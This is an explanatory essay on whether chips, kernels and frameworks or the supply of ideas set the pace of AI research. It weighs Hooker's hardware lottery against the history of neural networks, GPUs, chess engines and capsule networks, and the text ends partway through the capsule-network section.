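# Do hardware and software tools set the pace of AI research?

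## The research cycle and the three claims about tools

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) is largely experimental, because theory seldom settles in advance whether a change to a model will help. A researcher thinks of a change, writes it as a program, runs the program on specialised chips and compares the result with that of the unchanged model. The chips and their software are therefore part of the science's apparatus, much as telescopes are in astronomy. Some researchers hold that these tools, more than the supply of good ideas, determine which methods succeed and how fast new ones arrive. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls one version of this the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

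That view contains at least three separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. Telling them apart requires a few terms, which are easiest to learn by following one idea from a paper to a test result.

### From paper to test result

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token's list of numbers into a new list. In a common kind of layer called attention, the model compares every token with every other, so a text of 10,000 tokens needs 100 million comparisons. Suppose a researcher proposes to compare each token with only 250 others, chosen for their relevance. Leaving aside the computation needed to choose them, this takes 2.5 million comparisons, a fortieth as many. Layers that limit comparisons in this way are called sparse attention.

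The new layer is an algorithm, a sequence of steps stated precisely enough for a machine to carry out. Its speed depends on the hardware that runs it, which will almost certainly be an accelerator, a chip built to do many simple operations in parallel, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Accelerators are fastest at multiplying large, full tables of numbers. The sparse layer needs scattered entries instead, and the chip may spend longer fetching them than doing arithmetic on them. The new layer could therefore be only slightly faster than the old one, or even slower, despite making a fortieth of the comparisons.

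The researcher describes the layer in a framework, software such as PyTorch or JAX, perhaps in twenty lines of code, rather than programming the chip directly. For each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, the framework calls a kernel, a small program that carries out that operation and is tuned to one type of chip. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, may merge or reorder some operations. Chips, compilers, kernels and frameworks together make up the tooling stack. Engineers have spent years tuning kernels for ordinary attention, but the new layer may have none. The researcher must then either build the layer from existing kernels and accept that it runs slowly, or write a kernel herself, which takes a different and rarer skill.

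To test the layer, she trains two small models on the same text, one with each kind of attention, and compares how well they predict the next token and how long they took to train. Both runs use compute, which means an amount of computing power, often counted as chips multiplied by hours. Experiment compute is the compute used to test ideas rather than to train or serve the final model. It can make up most of a lab's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

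If the sparse model does worse per hour of chip time, the idea may be bad, or it may be good but implemented with a bad kernel. The result alone doesn't show which, and much of the argument about tools concerns this ambiguity.

### Thinking, coding, running, interpreting

A research cycle is one round of having an idea, coding it, running the experiment and reading the result. This division into stages is fairly standard. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers, who described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. *EXP-Bench* (2025), a test for AI agents drawn from published AI papers, requires an agent to design, implement and run complete experiments. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is more detailed, listing more than sixty tasks in six categories. Its "Run" category covers watching training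 runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and keeping models available to users.

How the time divides among the stages is much less settled. Owen's interviewees described planning as quick and coding and debugging as slow. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, and thought that an AI system able to do that sort of implementation would automate 60% of the work. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". The division also depends on the size of the experiment. In interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) found that coding tends to take up most of the time in small experiments, but that the main constraint on going faster overall was how long experiments take to run.

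Both sets of interviews date from 2024, before AI systems wrote much of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. So the coding stage has probably shrunk, at least inside the companies that build these systems.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the enthusiasm for machines built from many processors. About 40% of the instructions in working programs were "housekeeping" that apparently had to happen in sequence. Even if programmers cut that share by half or a little more, he reasoned, the housekeeping alone would hold the gain to between five and seven times, however many processors shared the remaining work. His paper contains no equation, but the principle now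 usually appears as one, here in the form that Saylor Academy uses:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time that the improved part took, and s is the factor by which that part gets faster. As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p) and never passes it.

Take a research cycle of ten days: four of coding, four of running, and two of thinking and interpreting. The split is invented for illustration. (Real figures would be welcome, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers allocate their time.)

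| Change | Coding | Running | Thinking and interpreting | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 days | 4 days | 2 days | 10 days | 1 |
| Coding ten times faster | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 6.4 days | 1.56 |
| Coding instant | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 days | 1.67 |
| Coding and running ten times faster | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.8 days | 3.57 |

A tenfold improvement in coding therefore makes the cycle a little over one and a half times as fast, and reducing coding time to zero would add little more. Faster coding also increases the benefit of faster chips. In the original cycle, running takes 40% of the time, so chips twice as fast would give a speed-up of 1.25. Once coding is ten times faster, running takes 62.5% of the remaining time, and the same chips would give a further speed-up of 1.45.

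Anthropic reports an internal example of this, in which human review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code grew. Cunningham and colleagues find the same pattern inside algorithms. If a method has two necessary parts whose compute requirements add up, and AI helps improve only one, progress comes in a "growth spurt" that stalls once the other part accounts for most of the compute.

One of the two ways to misuse the law is to assume that the workload stays fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for programs whose sequential share was 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula would have allowed roughly 110 to 200. The results differed because people with a bigger machine enlarge the problem to fill the time they have, instead of rerunning the old one. AI researchers with faster chips can likewise train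 larger test models. The cycle then still lasts ten days but the result is worth more, so an unchanged cycle time is poor evidence that better tools achieved nothing.

The other misuse is to treat the number of cycles as progress. Progress also depends on how much researchers learn from each cycle, which Amdahl's law does not cover. This distinction was at issue in a 2025 dispute over AI 2027, a forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research by enormous factors. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objected that such factors require nearly every research activity to accelerate, including data cleaning and the design of evaluations. The forecasters had already argued that an AI system that merely chose much better experiments could more than double the rate of progress, even if implementation took half of researchers' time and got no faster. The arithmetic is sound, but the critic answered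 that progress is not simply a product of factors, so a gain in one activity will not always make up for a bottleneck in another. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic admitted misreading parts of the forecast but still found the largest speed-ups hard to accept.

### Three claims

With the cycle in view, the claims about tools can be put exactly.

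1. The selection claim: tools decide which research ideas succeed. Given the same ideas and the same researchers but a different tooling stack, different ideas would have won.
2. The speed claim: tools and compute, not ideas, limit how fast algorithms improve. More compute or better tools would quicken the improvement considerably, and more ideas would quicken it very little.
3. The misdirection claim: success with a dominant general-purpose technology can draw research away from a better alternative.

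The speed claim needs a measure of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute is twice as efficient.

People who accept one of these claims tend to accept the others, but they don't have to. If chips ran every algorithm equally well but very slowly, the best idea would still win after a long wait, so the speed claim would hold and the selection claim would fail. The reverse would be true in a field that was short of ideas but had plenty of fast chips that were good only at multiplying full tables of numbers. Sparse methods would lose for lack of suitable hardware, but buying more of the same chips would not speed up research. Selection need not mean misdirection either, since the idea that best suits the tools may also be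 the best one. Misdirection can also have causes other than tools. If customers pay for one kind of model and journals reward work on it, researchers may abandon a better rival that would have run well on the same machines.

The selection claim depends on the tendency of research to stay with methods that existing tools support well, because switching takes time and hurts performance. This tendency might be called tooling inertia. The fit between successful methods and available chips is weak evidence for the claim, because engineers tune kernels and design chips for methods that have already succeeded. A good fit can therefore be the result of success as easily as its cause. An idea that ran badly on the tools of its day but won before anyone rebuilt them to suit it would count against the claim. So would a losing idea that still lost when given kernels as good as the winner's.

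The simplest argument for the speed claim is that machine learning is empirical, so somebody has to run the experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* states this argument in order to dispute it, on the ground that research labour may substitute for compute in AI more easily than it does for other inputs elsewhere. Anthropic makes a similar argument, describing large-scale research progress as "mostly a function of tools and resources", and says that its staff now have far more ideas and initiatives than they can pursue. But Anthropic has a stake in the matter, and those ideas are not necessarily good. The large share of compute that laboratories use for experiments is also weak evidence, because it shows only that they value experiments, which they might do whether or not a shortage of compute was holding them back.

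Evidence against the speed claim would include cases in which researchers got much better machines but improved their algorithms no faster, or in which people with little compute made large improvements. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gives a small example of the first kind. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repeated eight research projects on Nvidia H100 chips after earlier runs on the slower A6000, with three trials of each and matched budgets. Its average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its experiment design, not by compute. The scores are few, and the paper also finds that automated reviewers are too generous to papers written by agents. In addition, running poor experiments faster gains little. The result therefore illustrates a condition of the speed claim, that researchers must already have worthwhile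 experiments waiting for a machine.

One version of the speed claim is about coordination. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that today's tools limit how much research effort a project can use at once, because someone has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software for managing teams of AI agents would be one way to raise that limit. According to the article, however, a shortage of research inputs has usually been the more important bottleneck.

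### Four questions for a historical analogy

The misdirection claim is the hardest of the three to test, because it compares the research that happened with research that did not. Nobody can show that an alternative is better until someone develops it. People who make the claim about present-day AI therefore draw analogies to older technologies whose outcomes are known. Such analogies are easy to make, and four questions help to evaluate them.

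1. Was the dominant technology near a physical limit?
2. Was an alternative known?
3. Did the dominant technology draw money, people or measures of success away from it?
4. Did work done on the old technology carry over to the new?

A technology far from its limit still improves with further work, so staying with it may be sensible. A limit can also apply to only one part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency. Engineers can at most double its speed, whereas other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to.

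Whether an alternative was known must be judged by the evidence engineers had at the time, because in hindsight the eventual winner looks obvious and the candidates that failed are easy to overlook. If no alternative was known, tools could not have drawn research away from one, although a defender of the misdirection claim could fairly answer that none was found because nobody was funded to look.

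People who draw analogies most often skip the question about money and people. If an old technology flourished while a new one struggled, that shows only that the two existed together. The misdirection claim holds only if the old technology drew away funds or engineers that would otherwise have gone to the new one, or if the test of merit suited the old technology and made the new one look worse than it was. The old technology can also help the new one, with profits and demand from the old paying for the new one's development.

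How much time a diversion wasted depends on how much of the work carried over to the new technology. If the mathematics, the programs and the trained people all carried over, the years spent on the old technology were largely preparation. The analogy supports the misdirection claim most strongly where the answers are yes to the first three questions and no to the last.

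## How hardware decides which ideas succeed

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is the best-known defence of the selection claim. It combines a general argument about why ideas fail with one long historical example, the decades in which most AI researchers neglected neural networks. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Nearly all prominent AI systems now use neural networks, so the long neglect needs explaining.

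### Hooker's argument

Hooker's first premise, which she calls the Anna Karenina principle after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, is that an undertaking that needs several things will fail if any one of them is missing. A research idea needs a sound algorithm, but also data, software to express it in and a machine that can run it fast enough. Her earliest example of a good idea that failed for lack of hardware is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer that he designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making the parts precisely enough, and a century later engineers had to rediscover its main concepts.

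The second premise is that hardware and software are often the missing factor. The third is that researchers seldom do anything about it. This was different at first, when neural networks were themselves machines. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) describes one, the perceptron, whose weights were motorised electrical dials. Once general-purpose chips became cheap and fast, people who designed algorithms and people who designed chips began to work separately. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, according to figures Hooker cites. Researchers could not order one, so they came to treat hardware as a "sunk cost", something to work around.

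So a good idea can lose because no suitable machine exists, and its supporters probably won't build one. But this doesn't show that hardware is usually the deciding factor. If every factor is necessary, a lack of data will stop an idea just as a lack of chips will, and whichever factor arrives last will look decisive afterwards. Hooker therefore needs historical evidence that hardware was missing while the other factors were in place. She words her claim fairly carefully, attributing the delay to hardware "in large part".

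The example also doesn't fully fit her definition of a hardware lottery, which describes an idea that wins, because neural networks lost and later recovered. On her account, symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules of reasoning, won in the meantime. This approach suited Lisp and Prolog, the programming languages that AI researchers then favoured.

### Neural networks on ordinary processors

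To train a network, a program gives it an example, measures the error in its answer and works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes every weight slightly. Researchers discovered this procedure, called backpropagation, several times between the 1960s and the 1980s. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues applied it to convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns all over an image and therefore need far fewer weights. Most of the algorithms for deep learning, which is the training of networks with many layers, therefore existed by 1990. Hooker counts about three decades between these algorithms and their general acceptance, though 23 years passed between 1989 and the famous successes of 2012.

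Her explanation begins with the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip of an ordinary computer. A CPU keeps most of its data in a separate memory and fetches it through a single channel, a limitation called the von Neumann bottleneck. For example, a layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units has a million weights. To process one image, the CPU fetches each weight and uses it in one multiplication and one addition, then doesn't use it again until the next image. The arithmetic takes almost no time, so the chip is idle most of the time while weights are being fetched. The cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, solves the problem only for networks that fit in it.

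When a program processes a hundred images together, it uses each weight it fetches for a hundred multiplications. The calculation becomes the multiplication of one matrix (a table of numbers) by another, and a well-written program can keep a CPU busy with it. The CPU is then limited by its number of arithmetic units rather than by fetching data from memory. The special instructions available around 2010 let one CPU core run at most four times faster by doing several operations at once, whereas a GPU does hundreds at once. Hooker's statement that the bottleneck was "terribly ill-suited to matrix multiplies" doesn't distinguish between the memory limit and the arithmetic limit. GPUs eased both but didn't remove the memory limit, because they also keep most of their data in separate memory.

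In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues came close to running a controlled test of Hooker's explanation, ten years before she wrote it. They kept the old algorithm, plain backpropagation in plain networks, and changed the hardware. They trained the networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A graphics card sold for video games trained the networks 40 times as fast as the CPU in the same computer. Their best network, with 12 million weights, misread 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method, which was more complicated.

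That network took 114.5 hours to train. At a fortieth of the speed, it would have taken about six months. When researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier, CPU cores were at least 20 times slower still, so the same run would have taken about ten years. Ordinary progress in general-purpose chips contributed a factor of 20 to the total speedup of 800, and the switch to a different kind of chip contributed a factor of 40, so the switch mattered more, though not overwhelmingly.

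However, accuracy improved only slightly, from 39 errors to 35. Convolutional networks had already reached an error rate of 0.40% in 2003, and other researchers had trained deep networks one layer at a time. So Hooker overstates the case when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs. On a small problem, clever methods nearly made up for slow machines. GPUs made those methods unnecessary and, more importantly, allowed researchers to attempt larger problems.

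Besides using faster hardware, Cireşan and colleagues rotated, stretched and distorted every image a little before each pass through the training set, so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They credit this technique, which came from earlier work, with preventing such a large network from merely memorising its examples. All five of their networks trained on distorted images, so the results don't separate the effect of the extra data from that of the extra speed. The two are also related, because fast hardware can to some extent produce extra data. Distorting 60,000 images took a CPU 93 seconds per pass, and they moved the slowest part of that work to the GPU as well.

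Software also slowed progress. The GPUs that eventually revived neural networks were on sale for several years before most researchers could conveniently program them. Until Nvidia released the programming language CUDA in 2007, anyone who wanted to run a neural network on a GPU had to express the calculation as a series of drawing operations. A few people did so in 2005, with modest speed-ups.

### Data and training tricks

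LeCun himself, who helped to develop convolutional networks and saw them fall out of fashion, gives a more mixed explanation than Hooker does. The abstract of LeCun's paper says only that the available hardware and software tools "greatly influenced" progress. According to a reader's summary, *[Read Paper] Deep Learning Hardware* (2020), he names four causes of the decline in the mid-1990s:

- computers were slow;
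- there were few applications for which collecting a large labelled data set was worth the cost;
- flexible software for simulating networks took much effort to write;
- many research institutions were reluctant to release their code.

Of LeCun's four causes, one concerns chips, one concerns data and two concern software. They are good support for a claim about the whole tooling stack, but weaker support for one about hardware. LeCun is not neutral, since all four causes excuse the method he championed, but they are specific and match what Cireşan and colleagues had to supply.

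Researchers at the time also had a technical reason to doubt deep networks, known as the vanishing gradient. The correction that backpropagation sends through a network tends to shrink at every layer. If each layer passed on a third of it, less than one part in 19,000 would remain after nine layers, and the first layers would learn almost nothing. Cireşan and colleagues found that more training time was enough to train networks with up to nine hidden layers. But their nine-layer network had an error rate of 0.44%, compared with 0.35% for one with five layers and more weights. Faster chips evidently made the problem manageable at moderate depth, but much deeper networks also needed better training methods.

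### Why special chips were a poor bet

Essays from the early 1980s had already argued that neural networks would require massive parallelism, which raises the question of why nobody built a suitable machine sooner. Hooker divides the attempts of the following years into two groups. Machines such as the Connection Machine of 1985 and Japan's Fifth Generation computers suited logic programming, the style of symbolic AI, but served neural networks badly. (She puts the Ring Array Processor of 1989 in this group, which is odd, because engineers in Berkeley built it for neural networks.) Other chips suited neural networks but didn't survive, because every revision required new custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it.

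A chronology on the trade site mfgrobots, a weak source, suggests that loss of interest in neural networks also kept hardware built for them from catching on. It lists a 1991 chip for convolutional networks that found no use outside universities, and a successor, ANNA, that read handwriting. It also lists a digital version from 1996, DIANA, which ended up processing signals in mobile-phone towers because neural networks had gone out of favour. These chips would hardly have rescued deep learning anyway. ANNA stored each weight in six bits, which allows only 64 different values. That can be enough to run a trained network but is usually too coarse to train one.

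The commercial difficulty was that general-purpose chips kept getting better. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gave chip makers a predictable profit from doing the usual thing. Suppose that a firm designs a special chip ten times as fast as the general chip of the day, and needs three years to build it. General chips improve throughout. If they double in speed every *d* years, they draw level

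*d* × log₂(10) − 3

years after the special chip goes on sale, where log₂(10), about 3.32, is the number of doublings in a tenfold improvement.

| General chips double in speed every | Special chip's lead when it goes on sale | General chips draw level after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.5 times | 3.6 years |
| 3 years | 5 times | 7.0 years |
| 6 years | 7.1 times | 16.9 years |

The top row describes a poor investment. Hooker cites a rule of thumb that hardware is profitable only if it is used for more than three years, and 3.6 years leaves almost no margin for a delay or slow early sales. The middle row is closer to what happened, since Hooker estimates that microprocessors improved about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, or ten doublings in thirty years. Its seven-year period leaves more margin, but few investors would have counted on it when the industry was promising a doubling every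 two years. The bottom row resembles a world in which improvement in general-purpose chips has slowed. Hooker gives this slowdown as one reason firms have returned to specialized chips such as Google's TPU.

The table assumes that the firm never revises its chip. A firm that releases a new version every few years can keep its lead by using the same improved transistors as everyone else, but it must pay for the design again each time. Whether it can afford to do so depends on the number of customers. A design cost of $50 million adds $50,000 to the price of each chip if a thousand laboratories buy one, and $5 if ten million people do. Laboratories could not finance a parallel chip for neural networks in 1990, but video game players unintentionally financed one, the GPU. This is why Hooker calls its arrival in AI research a "hardware fluke".

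This is the most persuasive part of her case. It explains why the right hardware was missing without assuming that anyone was foolish, and why good arguments for building it would not have helped much. It also implies that the timing was luck, since the demand for better graphics had nothing to do with the merits of neural networks.

### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve GPUs

Hooker illustrates the point by comparing two experiments. In the first, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. One unit in the finished network responded to faces and could tell them from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".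 Other units responded to cats and to human bodies.

Hooker writes that a year after that work appeared at a conference, another paper solved the same task with "two CPU cores and four GPUs". Her figures are wrong. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes three servers, each with two four-core CPUs and four GPUs, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. That is still far less hardware than Google's system used. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's system at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000, though the second figure seems too low for the full 16-server cluster the article describes.

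The two experiments were similar, but the GPU network had 1.8 billion weights and a somewhat different structure, and its best face unit reached 88.2%. Andrew Ng worked on both. The CPU version came first and succeeded, so the idea did not need GPUs to work. But hardware limited who could try it, and an idea that only one company can test will have trouble spreading. Coates and colleagues remark that a thousand machines were probably out of reach for most researchers in the field.

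Le and colleagues also describe how slow machines can make an idea look worse than it is. Researchers usually shrank their networks and data sets until training took a practical amount of time. Le and colleagues conjectured that this was partly why earlier networks had found only simple features such as edges. If so, even a well-run small experiment would have given a misleading negative result. Their own network gives the conjecture some support, since a single-layer version reached only 71% on faces.

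But using GPUs also required faster connections between machines and changes to the neural network. Computing a set of corrections took milliseconds per image, but copying it between machines over an ordinary network would have taken at least eight seconds, so Coates and colleagues needed the expensive high-speed connections used in scientific supercomputers. Their first kernel for the main operation ran at 300 billion operations per second on a chip capable of more than a trillion. Each unit in the neural network took input from only a small patch of the image, which left most of the weight matrix empty, and GPUs process full matrices more efficiently. Coates and colleagues therefore grouped the units into blocks that shared the same patch, which replaced the mostly empty matrix with many small full ones. Speeds rose to between 700 and 885 billion operations per second. This is the selection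 claim at its smallest scale, since the researchers altered an idea to fit a chip, though the change does not seem to have harmed the results.

They then used all 16 servers to train a network with 11 billion weights, the largest yet reported, but it did worse on every test they ran.

| Object | Always answering "no" | Best unit, 1.8 billion weights | Best unit, 11 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
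| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Coates and colleagues suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms. Cheap computing allowed a fair test of learning from unlabelled images, but this did not become the method that established deep learning. It was overtaken by supervised learning, which means training on examples with the right answer attached. LeCun's 2019 slides described AI by then as "mostly supervised learning".

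### Sending GPUs or a paper back to 2008

A popular thought experiment is meant to separate the contribution of hardware from that of ideas. You can send one of two things back to 2008. The first is a stock of modern GPUs, with whatever they need to run. The second is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Which would have made modern AI arrive sooner?

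People who choose the GPUs point to AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by more than ten percentage points and persuaded much of the field to use neural networks. Its designers took methods that others had invented (convolutions, backpropagation and a simple unit called the rectified linear unit) and used GPUs to apply them on a larger scale. If only a shortage of computing power held these methods back, plentiful computing power would have shown their worth sooner, and the remaining inventions would have followed.

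People who choose the paper reply that scaling up is itself a research problem. Nobody can add a thousand GPUs to the methods of 2008 and expect a good language model, because the methods break in ways that someone has to diagnose. On this view, the main limit for most of the period was the time researchers needed to think of experiments, program them and interpret the results, and they spent little of their time waiting for the machine. Researchers in 2008 would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, if they had been given modern hardware, but with the paper they could have had a small working language model within a year or so.

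MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a post from 2026, puts prices on part of this dispute. It assumes that training a current leading model takes about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and asks what that many would have cost at different dates, in today's money. On ENIAC, the American army's computer of 1946, the bill would have been about $9 billion trillion. On Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, it would have been $12 billion, and on GPUs rented in 2026 it is $105 million. (The post gives the fall between 1946 and 2012 as 719 trillion-fold, but its own figures imply about 700 billion-fold.)

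There is no figure for 2008, but the post's figures allow a rough estimate. A 114-fold fall between 2012 and 2026 means the price halved about every two years. At that rate, the price in 2008 would have been about $46 billion, more than any laboratory could have raised for an unproven idea. A small model would have cost far less. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights that appeared in 2021, took roughly 1.5 × 10²² operations, which by the same method would have cost about $7 million in 2008. That estimate is probably too low, since Titan used GPUs and most large machines in 2008 did not, and it covers one successful run but not the failed runs before it. Even so, the people who would send the paper are right that a laboratory could have afforded to train a modest transformer in 2008, provided that somebody already knew it would work.

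A paper from the future contains a design and evidence that it works, so its readers can skip the experiments that fail. They would have used the GPUs to run those experiments, so the benefits of the paper and the GPUs overlap. The paper's value also depends on hardware. "Attention Is All You Need" recommended the transformer partly because it trains quickly on parallel hardware. On the CPUs of 2008, the transformer would have lost some of that advantage over its rivals.

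MIT FutureTech argues that hardware efficiency was the main constraint on AI for seventy years and that ideas often came before the hardware they needed. Claude Shannon described the statistical prediction of text in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt discussed deep networks in 1962. MIT FutureTech also quotes the researchers Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that the speed of their computers kept neural networks small. Their remark is stronger evidence than most later recollections because they made it before anyone knew how neural networks would turn out. But cheaper computing would have helped almost any method. The history of computing prices is therefore good evidence that a lack of computing power in general held AI back, but it provides little evidence about whether a different type of chip would have led a different method to succeed.

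Two small-scale cases show that the value of extra hardware depends on whether the method improves with scale, which was hard to know before someone tried it. Cireşan and colleagues ran an old algorithm on a machine 40 times as fast, and it beat every rival on its benchmark. When Coates and colleagues used extra hardware to give another method six times as many weights, it performed slightly worse.

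### A modern chess engine on an old computer

The second gift is easier to test in chess, where people can run new programs at old speeds and measure the result exactly. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips. Hooker mentions chess as an exception to the economics of specialized chips, because the prestige of beating a champion attracted corporate money. Deep Blue's algorithms were simple by modern standards, and its strength came from its hardware.

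*Measuring hardware overhang*, an August 2020 forum post, examines how much of that hardware better software would have made unnecessary. It imitates slower and slower computers by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, can examine. Stockfish played some 10,000 matches against restricted copies of itself and against older rivals. Published benchmarks then gave the year when an ordinary computer could reach each search speed. The results are in Elo, a rating scale on which a player with a 200-point lead can expect to score about three-quarters of the available game points.

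Stockfish played at Kasparov's level, 2,850 points, when slowed to 68 million instructions per second. A 486 desktop computer sold in 1994 could run 70 million. With the algorithms of the 2010s, a desktop machine could therefore have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue did. The author estimates that better algorithms contributed as much as ten years of hardware progress, or a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives the same program a rating of about 3,000 points on a typical 1997 PC.

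He simulated the old computers but left the memory at a modern size, which makes the 486 look stronger than it was. Contributors to the chess-programming forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* recalled that such machines had only 4 to 8 megabytes. But the same thread includes an estimate that Stockfish 11, a later version, would reach 2,900 to 2,950 points on a slow mid-1990s Pentium, and he reports elsewhere that memory has little effect on the program's strength. The date could be off by a year or two without changing the conclusion.

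In 2021 he tried the reverse, as *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes. His first attempt failed because a program from the 1990s lost all 1,000 of its games against a current one. He then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times the computing power to play as well as the newer one, while affordable processors had become only eight times as fast. That eightfold gain closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on which ratings he used, so he attributes the other 50% to 70% to algorithms. He tested only games of half a minute or less.

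These results count against the view that hardware alone sets the pace, because the program had not been written in 1994 even though the hardware to run it existed. But they don't show whether anyone could have developed it then. Stockfish's developers improve the program by playing new versions against old ones, which takes a great deal of computing. Some progress in algorithms may therefore depend on better hardware, which makes such experiments easier to run.

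The ranking of neural-network and conventional chess programs depends on the machine they run on. Leela Chess Zero is built around a neural network, and programs of this kind can beat conventional ones on modern machines. Slowed to the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium, it reaches a rating of about 3,000, and Stockfish 8, a conventional program, plays equally well with half the computing power. A researcher who compared the two fairly on a 1990s computer would have chosen the conventional program, and would have been right for that computer. In practice, the conventional program would have had an even larger advantage, because nobody could have trained the network at the time.

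### How much was chance

Another objection is that "lottery" is the wrong word, even if much of this history is right. On this view, brains and artificial neural networks work on the same principle, as large, flexible networks that learn largely by predicting what comes next, and the methods that succeed are those that do this efficiently on the available hardware. A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, so its connections are sparse and seldom active. A modern GPU may draw 700 watts or more and works best with full matrices, so networks on GPUs are dense and do by brute force what a brain does with little energy. Physical limits on moving and storing data largely determine how chips are designed, so the hardware is not arbitrary either. A different history of computing would have produced networks that looked different but did much the same thing.

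The objection is compatible with the selection claim for particular methods and contradicts it only for the underlying principle. On this view, an algorithm needs hardware that fits it reasonably well, which is why researchers left CPUs for GPUs, and chips more like brains would favour a family of methods that hardly anyone has explored. The argument about the principle rests on a comparison of two kinds of system that are more clearly alike in outline than in detail. Physics may explain why a parallel chip suits neural networks, but it doesn't explain why such chips became cheap around 2005 rather than 1990 or 2020. Hooker's account of the games market is still the better explanation of that timing.

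Hooker admits that the general question is difficult to settle, because there are few cases to learn from and it is "hard to model the counterfactual" of the same idea on different hardware. She expects chip makers to correct some of the present bias, since they were already adding support for sparse matrices in 2020, but only for techniques that most of the field already agrees are useful. For newer ideas, she turns to present-day cases such as capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on CPUs and very badly on accelerators. Researchers can use such cases to measure the resources needed to try an idea, though not to show that the idea should have succeeded.

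## What it costs to leave the standard software

Software can favour one idea over another even when everyone has the same computers. Hooker calls this a software lottery. Her example is Lisp and Prolog, the languages AI researchers favoured until the mid-1990s. A Prolog programmer writes facts and rules, such as "X can fly if X is a bird and X is not a penguin", and the system works out what follows from them. That suits symbolic AI very well. The matrix multiplications of a neural network were cumbersome to write in either language, so most neural network researchers used lower-level languages such as C++. By Hooker's account, they had no clearly suitable language until Matlab in 1992, and no good range of tools until after 2000.

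The fit between language and method is weak evidence here too, because John McCarthy designed Lisp in the late 1950s for the symbolic research he was already doing. Symbolic AI shaped Lisp at least as much as Lisp favoured symbolic AI. A neural network in C++ took longer to write, but it ran as fast as the machine allowed. Today, a researcher who leaves the standard software can lose time and also much of the chip's speed.

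### Six kernels in place of one

Capsule networks, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton first made work in 2017, show how the speed is lost. A unit in an ordinary neural network outputs one number. A capsule outputs a short list of numbers, a vector, whose length represents the probability that some object or part is in the image and whose direction represents its position, size and orientation. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the network passes every vector through a function called squash, which shortens it without turning it. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, give the formula, where |v| is the length of the vector v:

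squash(v) = |v| v / (1 + |v|²)

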